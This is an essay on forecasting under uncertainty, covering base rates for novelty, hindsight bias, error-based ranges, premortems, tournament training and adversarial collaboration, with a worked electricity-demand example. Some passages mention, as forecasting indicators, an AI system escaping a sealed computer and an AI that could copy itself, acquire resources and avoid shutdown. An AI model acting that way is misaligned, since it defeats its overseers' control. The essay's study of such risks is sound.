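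The answer also depends on how the engineers classify causes. If they group the twelve rare causes into broader categories, such as "pump failure", the number of categories seen only once might drop to two and the estimate to 5%. Both estimates could be right, because the first is about new specific causes and the second is about new broad categories. The engineers should use whichever classification matches their decision. A new kind of pump failure may need only a new spare part.

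If no kind has occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, which breaks Cromwell's rule. A forecaster should then use a small positive figure.

The statistician Sandy Zabell examined the theory behind such estimates in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992). As Steele and Stefánsson explain, he dealt with kinds that nobody can name by giving probabilities to hypotheses abstract enough to cover whatever turns up. The engineers can likewise give probabilities to patterns such as "the third shutdown had the same cause as the first, and the second had a different one", which make sense whatever the causes are. This is compatible with Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge, because the estimate concerns how often new kinds appear, not what they will be.

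In one of the simplest models of this type, the chance of a new kind after $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\theta}{n+\theta}$$

where a larger $\theta$ means more variety. With $\theta = 17$, the chance is about 30% after 40 cases and 4% after 400. Novelty becomes rarer but never stops.

This reasoning assumes that the same 40 shutdowns were equally likely to happen in any order. The assumption fails when the process changes. Suppose the engineers continue until they have 400 records, and only four causes have occurred exactly once, which gives an estimated 1% chance that the next shutdown will have a new cause. Then the company replaces its gas turbines with fusion reactors. New causes might account for half of the next twenty shutdowns, and the engineers could not have predicted this from their records. A long stable period makes this structural error worse, because the estimate is lowest when the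 engineers have seen the most of the old process.

The method is even less useful for very large changes, because there are so few of them. If someone counts steam power, electricity and computing as the three great technological changes since 1750, each is a kind seen once, so the estimate is $3/3$, or a 100% chance that the next great change will be of a new kind. That may well be true, but it doesn't help forecasters predict when the change will come or prepare for it.

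### Foresight and hindsight

After a surprise, people often feel that they should have thought of it. Lukas Gloor, who writes about risks from AI, describes this feeling in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*. During the Covid pandemic, he had expected a much larger difference between countries with and without lockdowns than there was. He had not accounted for people choosing to stay home once hospitals filled up and friends fell ill.

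He thinks he made similar mistakes about AI. He did not foresee that a product like ChatGPT would suddenly make the public and politicians take the risks seriously. Early discussions of those risks also focused heavily on whether an advanced AI system could escape from a sealed computer, but companies later connected their systems to the internet because it was profitable.

Gloor suggests that in each case he had forecast one quantity well enough but forgotten that people would react to it. This made his forecasts "incongruent", meaning that their parts didn't fit together. In his Covid forecast, for example, hospitals were overflowing while people went to restaurants as usual. Checking a forecast for this sort of mismatch takes little effort.

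But he also admits that some of his feeling may come from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by having people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving the things that happened higher probabilities than they really had.

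Written records are the best protection against this, because they show what people could think of at the time. Gloor's Covid example was foreseeable, because by 2009 epidemiologists had published models in which people avoid contact as they become aware of an outbreak. The internet example was also at least partly foreseeable. In the comments on Gloor's post, Kaj Sotala pointed out that he and a co-author had written in 2015 about the financial incentives to deploy increasingly capable AI. He had repeated the point in a 2018 book chapter, and another commenter owned the book but had never reached that chapter. Sotala added that he had missed some important details, such as how companies would release their models. Someone had already thought of these possibilities, so the people they surprised lacked information that others had.

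The ChatGPT example is less clear. Gloor thinks it would have been hard for anyone to describe today's language models before GPT-2 (2019), but that a sudden public awakening became foreseeable between GPT-2 and GPT-3 (2020). He says he is sure many people saw it coming. Without their predictions from the time, it is hard to know how many did, or how many other awakenings they expected that never came.

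Those failed expectations matter because a habit of reasoning that leads forecasters to expect every real surprise may also lead them to expect many false ones. Another commenter on Gloor's post thinks people who speculate about disasters commonly underestimate how strongly others will react to danger, and calls this "sleepwalk bias". Testing that claim would require counting the dangers people ignored as well as those they reacted to. The public did little about pandemic warnings before 2020, so a forecaster who always expected a strong reaction would have been wrong.

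Even a foreseeable event may have deserved only a low probability. If someone in 2020 had listed twenty possible developments in AI and correctly given each a 10% chance, about two would have happened, and both would look obvious now. Anyone who had left those two off their list could learn from the mistake that they should have given each a 10% chance, not 90%.

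## Practices that keep forecasts open to revision

Forecasters can't list every possibility, but they can adopt practices that expose mistakes early and make forecasts easier to revise. Psychologists and statisticians have tested some of these practices, mostly on short-range questions.

### Ranges based on past errors

One way to decide how uncertain a forecast should be is to measure how wrong similar forecasts have been. The US Energy Information Administration publishes an Annual Energy Outlook with central forecasts of quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, grouped old Outlook forecasts by how many years ahead they looked and calculated each one's percentage error. They then put a normal curve around each new forecast, as wide as the past errors at the same distance. The 90%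 range is roughly

$$\hat{y}\,(1 \pm 1.645\,s_H)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the central forecast and $s_H$ is the standard deviation of past errors at a horizon of $H$ years. If ten-year forecasts have had errors with a standard deviation of 12%, a new ten-year forecast of 100 gets a range of about 80 to 120.

Kaack and colleagues estimated the errors from data up to 2002 and tested the ranges on Outlooks from 2003 to 2014, for 18 quantities. The Outlooks also contain high and low scenarios, which readers can easily take as limits on what will happen. On average, the actual value fell between them only 14% of the time. (The agency attaches no probability to its scenarios, so this is a warning to readers more than a failed forecast.) The ranges based on past errors did significantly better for nearly all the quantities, judged by a score that extends the Brier score to whole ranges:

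$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the quantity will be $x$ or less, $y$ is the actual value, and the bracket equals 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

Correcting the central forecasts for past bias usually made them worse, because forecasts that had been too high for years often became too low. For 10 of the 18 quantities, assuming no change from the latest value would have been more accurate than the agency's central forecast.

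The method assumes that new errors will be like old ones. If they are, and $n$ past errors are independent, the chance that the next error will be larger than all of them is $1/(n+1)$. Kaack and colleagues used 19 past errors for forecasts twelve years ahead, which would imply a 5% chance if the errors were independent. But twelve-year forecasts made in consecutive years overlap by eleven years, so the 19 errors contain about as much information as two or three independent ones. With three, the chance is 25%.

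*Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) reports that 90% ranges built from past errors covered close to 90% of outcomes over more than twelve years of day-ahead electricity demand forecasts. Day-ahead forecasters get a new error every day and can notice when the old ones stop being a good guide, but someone forecasting twelve years ahead may get only a few chances to do so in a career.

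### Widening experts' ranges

New technologies have no record of past forecast errors, so forecasters have to ask experts for a range, and these ranges are usually too narrow. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, suspected that technical experts think mainly about the technology and overlook policy, economics and the adoption of new products. They had people who understand these subjects prepare briefings. In a pilot study, forecasters who received the briefings gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

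Wider ranges are an improvement if experts are overconfident, but the pilot couldn't show that the new ranges were wide enough. A briefing can also widen a range that was already right. Experts also widened their ranges after a workshop in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays. In both studies, the researchers measured how the experts' confidence changed but not whether their accuracy improved.

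*Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combines 16 surveys in which 169 experts estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. Researchers should soon be able to run a better test by comparing these estimates with actual 2030 costs to see which survey designs produced ranges of the right width.

Simpler changes to the question may help too. The review *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* mentions a suggestion to ask separately for the lowest plausible value, the highest and the middle one, so that people don't settle on a few obvious possibilities. It adds that very little evidence supports this or any other choice.

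Researchers can also ask experts to describe a technology rather than forecast its future. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each site needs its own design. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar traits. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. This approach is sensible because engineers know more about parts than about future prices. But everyone involved already knew that solar panels had become cheap, which may have influenced the ratings.

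### Considering the opposite

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a way to make people judge evidence more fairly. They gave students with strong views on capital punishment two studies, one with evidence that it deters murder and one with evidence that it doesn't. Students usually find fault with whichever study contradicts them and come away with a more extreme view. Asking them to be as objective as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

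A forecaster who dismisses a failed test of a new battery because the sample was small can likewise ask whether a successful test of that size would have impressed them. The students were evaluating evidence they were given, though, and nobody scored them on predictions.

In a 1980 experiment, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People who first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong became better calibrated, while writing down reasons in favour did not help.

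Listing more reasons a forecast could be wrong doesn't always make forecasters more open to revising it. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people how the war between the British and the Gurkhas might have ended differently. Those asked for ten ways found the task so hard that they concluded the real ending had been more or less inevitable, while those asked for two did not. Forecasters should probably stop at two or three good objections.

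The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem, in which members of a group imagine, before committing to a plan, that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person writes down why, and the group goes through the answers. This makes it acceptable to voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people evaluating a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence after a premortem than after listing the plan's advantages and disadvantages.

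A premortem, in which a group imagines that its plan has certainly failed and looks for the causes, takes little effort and may well be useful, but there is no good evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate. People often say that imagining a failure this way makes them 30% better at identifying its causes, but the 1989 experiments behind that claim counted the reasons people gave without checking whether they were right. A premortem can also lead a group to abandon a sound plan.

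### The danger of vivid scenarios

Premortems and scenario exercises ask people to imagine particular futures, and imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

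Adding detail to a forecast can make it more convincing without making it more likely. At a 1982 conference, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it also requires a suspension, but the invasion provides a reason for the suspension and so makes the scenario sound more convincing.

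In *How Not To Predict The Future*, Hickman describes a related mistake she made in September 2022, when she forecast whether Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might lose the post, including death, retirement and a coup, gave each a small probability and combined them. This left him a 72% chance of staying, while the average on the forecasting site was 94%, and he did stay. She had found it easy to keep thinking of ways he might lose the post, but hard to tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Twenty such ways have a combined chance of about 18% if each is given 1%, but only 0.2% if each is given 0.01%.

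Hickman also found that breaking a question into steps can produce almost any answer. When her forecasting group estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, she multiplied six conditional probabilities from one well-known model and got 16.1%. A colleague's model, with four factors, gave her 1.7%. Both models seemed reasonable to her. She recommends trying several models, averaging their results, and adjusting the average by feel. The large gap between the two estimates shows that the choice of model matters more than any single number in it.

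Scenarios are still useful despite these problems, because they can reveal weak points in a plan whatever their probability. But the problems are a reason to estimate probabilities separately from writing scenarios. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the broad outcome first, then write the scenarios, and raise the estimate only if a scenario contains a fact they had overlooked.

### Training and small updates

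The best experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and Tetlock's tournament team. In 2014 Mellers and colleagues reported on its first two years, in which they randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, and to work alone or in teams. Trained volunteers learned to start from base rates, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Training, teamwork and grouping the top 2% of first-year forecasters into teams all improved accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from training at 8% to 12% and the gain from picking the best forecasters at 25% to 40%. A 10% gain would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18.

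Forecasters can also try calibration training. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a few hours of practice on hundreds of quiz questions. Someone might learn from this that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and correct for it. But quizzes give answers immediately, and the correction may not carry over to questions about 2050.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts that people in the tournament made on nearly 500 questions over four years. They reported in 2020 that the most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while less accurate ones tended to repeat their first answer or to change it rarely and by a lot. This doesn't prove that small revisions improve accuracy, since someone whose first forecast is good has less reason to make a large change. But forecasters randomly assigned to training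 also made smaller revisions, which seemed to account for part of their advantage in accuracy.

Forecasters can also revise too much. Hickman recalls a question about whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. When the ruling junta published election rules and announced tests of voting machines, the average forecast rose from 35% to 58% in under a month. Some forecasters doubled their estimates on news they should partly have expected. No elections followed, and by December the average was near zero.

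The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a way to check for this in 2021. If someone uses information well, nobody can predict the direction of their next revision. It follows that the squares of all their revisions on a question, including the last jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known, should on average add up to

$$p_0(1-p_0)$$

where $p_0$ is the first forecast. For questions that start at 20%, this is 0.16. A forecaster whose total averages 0.25 over many such questions is overreacting, and one whose total averages 0.10 is moving too slowly.

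According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones whose sensible answers lay between 10% and 90%. The findings about training, teams and small updates may therefore not apply to forecasts for decades ahead. Someone forecasting an election in six months sees relevant news every week, but little of this week's news bears on the energy supply of 2055. A forecaster who keeps making small changes to that longer forecast may only be following headlines. If a hard transition begins, a long-range forecaster may also have to make the kind of large revision that was typical of the weaker participants in the tournament.

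### Committing in advance

People who have been wrong can usually find a reason to keep their view, as Tetlock's experts did when they said they had almost been right. Forecasters can make this harder by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues recommend this to governments planning for advanced AI. For instance, they suggest that officials reconsider plans based on slow progress if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI takes over more than half of AI research. The software test is reasonably clear, but people could argue for years about what counts as half of research.

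A sign is useful only if the forecaster would revise the forecast on seeing it. Let $q$ be the probability that the sign appears, and let $p_{yes}$ and $p_{no}$ be the forecasts one would make with and without it. Today's forecast has to be the average of the two:

$$p = q\,p_{yes} + (1-q)\,p_{no}$$

A forecaster might give an event a 20% chance and expect to raise that to 50% if a certain sign appears. If the sign has a 30% chance of appearing, the forecaster must also be ready to drop to about 7% if it doesn't. People often promise to worry more if something alarming happens, but forget to promise to worry less if it doesn't.

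Forecasters can also make dated predictions about the years before a long-term forecast comes due. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would be a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the regime had only a 20% chance of surviving but a 90% chance of building the bomb if it did. The other gave it a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of building the bomb if it did. Because their final forecasts were identical, nobody could have told them apart until 2007. If they had also forecast whether the regime would survive until 2002, its survival would have badly surprised the first person, and their forecasts for 2007 should then have moved far apart.

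In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster predicts that driverless cars will provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, because he expects their share to double every year. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, so it will be possible to check which forecast was closer well before 2030. He says that a single year without growth, perhaps after an accident and new regulations, would change his forecast dramatically. If the share still doubled in the other years, the 2030 figure would be half as large.

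The answer to a precise short-term question can reveal little about the long term. The Wharton School ran a public forecasting challenge on new vehicles, in which 1,530 people made more than 9,500 forecasts on the first 13 questions, according to the Mack Institute's *What We Learned, and What’s Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge*. Wharton's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2018) lists questions from a later round. One asked whether Tesla would announce a factory in China before 1 July 2018. The answer was no, but nine days after the deadline Tesla signed an agreement to build one in Shanghai. Another asked whether the self-driving company Waymo would open a driverless service to the public by the same date. The answer was yes, but such services took years to spread beyond a few places. Forecasters need several indicators, because the answer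 on any one of them can depend on a date or a definition.

### Adversarial collaboration

People who disagree can design a test together. Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration, and Tetlock and colleagues have proposed stricter rules for it. Each side must first be able to state the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction. They then agree on a study, limit in advance the excuses they may make if the results go against them, and say how much each possible result would change their minds.

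Suppose sceptics see a 10% chance that experts will show a clear advantage in forecasts of more than 25 years, while optimists see a 50% chance. If the advantage appears, the evidence favours the optimists by 5 to 1, and an observer who began undecided should now give them an 83% chance of being right. If it doesn't appear, the evidence favours the sceptics by only 0.9 to 0.5, and the observer should give them 64%. This shift is smaller because the optimists' prediction was less bold than the sceptics'.

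Afterwards, independent reviewers score each side on how hard it tried to explain the result away and whether its explanations led to new, testable predictions. Anyone who goes back on a bet without a testable reason fails. Reviewers would have to use their judgement, and bets on forecasts more than 25 years ahead take decades to settle, so the rules work best for shorter-term questions that both sides accept as relevant.

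The Forecasting Research Institute tried this kind of collaboration in April and May 2023, bringing together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Its 2022 tournament had left superforecasters and AI specialists far apart on the subject. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a "concerned" group made up entirely of specialists and a sceptical group made up mostly of superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%.

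Participants read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer should narrow the groups' gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one.

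Part of the reason is arithmetical. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and gives a sign a 10% chance of appearing can't consistently promise to raise that estimate above 1.2% if the sign appears, because 10% of 1.2% is already 0.12%. Only a sign that the sceptic considers very unlikely could bring the two groups close together. Some signs wouldn't change a forecast. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's notes on its calculations, a participant called Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and would keep it there after a deadly cyberattack, so asking about cyberattacks can't help settle her disagreement with anyone.

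The two groups seemed to disagree about how the world works. The sceptics thought large changes usually come slowly and gave more weight to base rates, while the concerned group thought machines more capable than people would make those base rates a poor guide. The researchers found little sign that people had failed to engage or had misunderstood each other, and different expectations about the years to 2030 explained little of the gap. The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, where the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which suggests that much of the dispute is about speed.

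The study was small, and its participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it may understate how far ordinary people would move. Some of the signs were also unclear. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether one sign required an AI system to break into secured private computing clusters, which would be much harder than meeting the other criteria. Agreeing on signs beforehand is of little use if both groups can later claim the same event as a victory.

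### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do some of this work. In the draft paper *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects started after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money, so no model could have read the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and three trained investors.

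The human rankings had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the final ranking. Several models scored above 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. This is good evidence that models can judge a sales pitch, but 30 projects is a small sample, and a Kickstarter campaign lasts at most two months. It is also easier to predict from a description whether a project will raise money than whether the product will matter in 2045.

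The Forecasting Research Institute reported in October 2025 that superforecasters still predicted public events more accurately than the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 in its ongoing test. The Institute expected models to catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

Language models could make it much easier to revise forecasts. A company could use one to review a thousand forecasts every morning, or ask it the same question in ten different ways and look for contradictions. It would be hard to test whether the models are good at long-range forecasting. A researcher can't test today's models by asking them to forecast 2015 from the perspective of 1990, because their training data covers 2015. The researcher would have to train a model only on texts from before 1990, or wait to see how the forecasts made by today's models turn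 out.

The models may also share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This matters because averaging cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share. If each of $n$ forecasters has a typical error $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation $\rho$, their average has a typical error of

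$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging forecasts from ten people whose errors are independent cuts the error by 68%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging cuts the error by only 20%, and using a thousand forecasters would hardly improve on that. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging people's forecasts of borders and nuclear weapons helped more over 25 years than over 5 or 10, probably because much of the disagreement in the 25-year forecasts was random. Csaszar and colleagues found that neither groups of models nor mixed groups of models and people beat the best single model.

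Agreement among several AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among several people who reached the same answer separately. Agreement among models is least reliable before an abrupt transition, because they have all learnt from descriptions of the same past. If most forecasters consult the same few models, their own forecasts will become more alike too.

### A forecast from start to finish

An invented example shows how the practices fit together. A country uses 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2026. Its grid operator will need a new long-distance line if demand in 2038 is above 400 TWh, and asks an analyst, Maya, how likely that is. She first writes down which official statistic will settle the question.

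**Base rate.** Maya finds 40 twelve-year periods in similar countries. Demand grew by a third or more in six of them, which gives 15%.

The operator's central forecast for 2038 is 340 TWh. The errors in its past twelve-year forecasts had a standard deviation of 15%, which is 51 TWh here. A normal curve with that spread gives a 90% range of 256 to 424 TWh and a 12% chance of more than 400 TWh. She settles on 14%, between that 12% and the other estimate.

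**Catch-all.** Maya lists what could change demand: data centres, electric cars and heating, more efficient appliances, and factory closures. Past errors already include the surprises of the past, so she needs the catch-all only for something larger than anything in the record. She gives it 10%. She thinks a new use for electricity is a likelier surprise than a sudden collapse in demand, and puts the chance of exceeding 400 TWh in that case at 40%. Her forecast becomes

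$$0.9 \times 14\% + 0.1 \times 40\% \approx 17\%$$

**Signs.** She predicts that demand in 2030 will be about 313 TWh, with a 90% range of 282 to 344 based on the errors in the operator's four-year forecasts. If demand is outside that range, she will re-examine the whole model. She will also check whether new data centres and factories have signed grid contracts for more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2029. She counts only signed contracts because developers often apply in several places and build in only one. She thinks contracts have a 60% chance of passing 5 gigawatts if demand is going to pass 400 TWh, and a 15% chance if it isn't.

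At the end of 2029 the contracts total 5.6 gigawatts. A total of at least 5 gigawatts was four times as likely if demand was going to pass 400 TWh as if it wasn't, so the odds rise from 17:83 to 68:83, and Maya raises her forecast from 17% to 45%. If the contracts had stayed below 5 gigawatts, she would have lowered it to 9%.

The operator had decided in 2026 to buy land for the line if the forecast reached 30% and to start building at 50%, so it buys the land. The weakest numbers are Maya's two guesses about the contracts. If the sign was only twice as likely with high demand as without it, the forecast should be 29%, just below the threshold for buying land. Writing the guesses down in 2026 lets a colleague challenge them and stops Maya from choosing new ones in 2029 to suit the answer she wants.

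### Objections

These practices take time. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration each spent dozens of hours on it and hardly changed their minds. *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* notes that few organisations use the methods that tournaments have tested, and effort is probably one reason. But the quick methods are among the better supported. The tournament's training took about an hour, and an analyst with a spreadsheet of old forecasts can calculate a range from past errors in an afternoon. Adversarial collaboration makes sense for a few disputes where much depends on who is right.

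Open-minded forecasters may also waste their attention on cranks. Setting signs in advance gives some protection, because the forecaster can ask for a prediction instead of an argument. For example, an inventor who says that a new engine will replace all others by 2040 can be asked to name something that should happen by 2028 and that other engineers don't expect. If he refuses, or if his prediction fails, the forecaster has a good reason to stop listening. This test will reject a few sound ideas, since some technologies show nothing measurable for decades, but it takes far less time than studying every engine.

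Forecasters should also avoid giving each strange idea a 1% probability out of politeness. Doing this for a hundred ideas would imply that one of them is likely to be true, which is the mistake Hickman made about Xi Jinping.

The most serious objection is that openness can become a refusal to commit. Someone who answers every question with "it could go either way", or gives a range wide enough to include anything, can never be shown to be wrong. Scoring deals with this. Statisticians score a 90% range by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the actual value misses it, and lower scores are better. If demand turns out to be 350 TWh, Maya's range of 256 to 424 scores 168, while a range of 0 to 1,000 scores 1,000. If demand had reached 440 TWh, her range would have missed and scored 488, still much better than the wider range's 1,000.

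Constant revision can be another way to avoid commitment if people remember only the last forecast. The tournament's organisers prevented this by averaging each person's score over every day a question was open, so someone who said 10% for eleven months and 95% in the last week got little credit for the 95%. Revising a forecast needn't delay a decision either. The grid operator fixed its thresholds three years before it bought the land, and Maya could then revise her forecast as often as the evidence required without reopening the argument about what to do.
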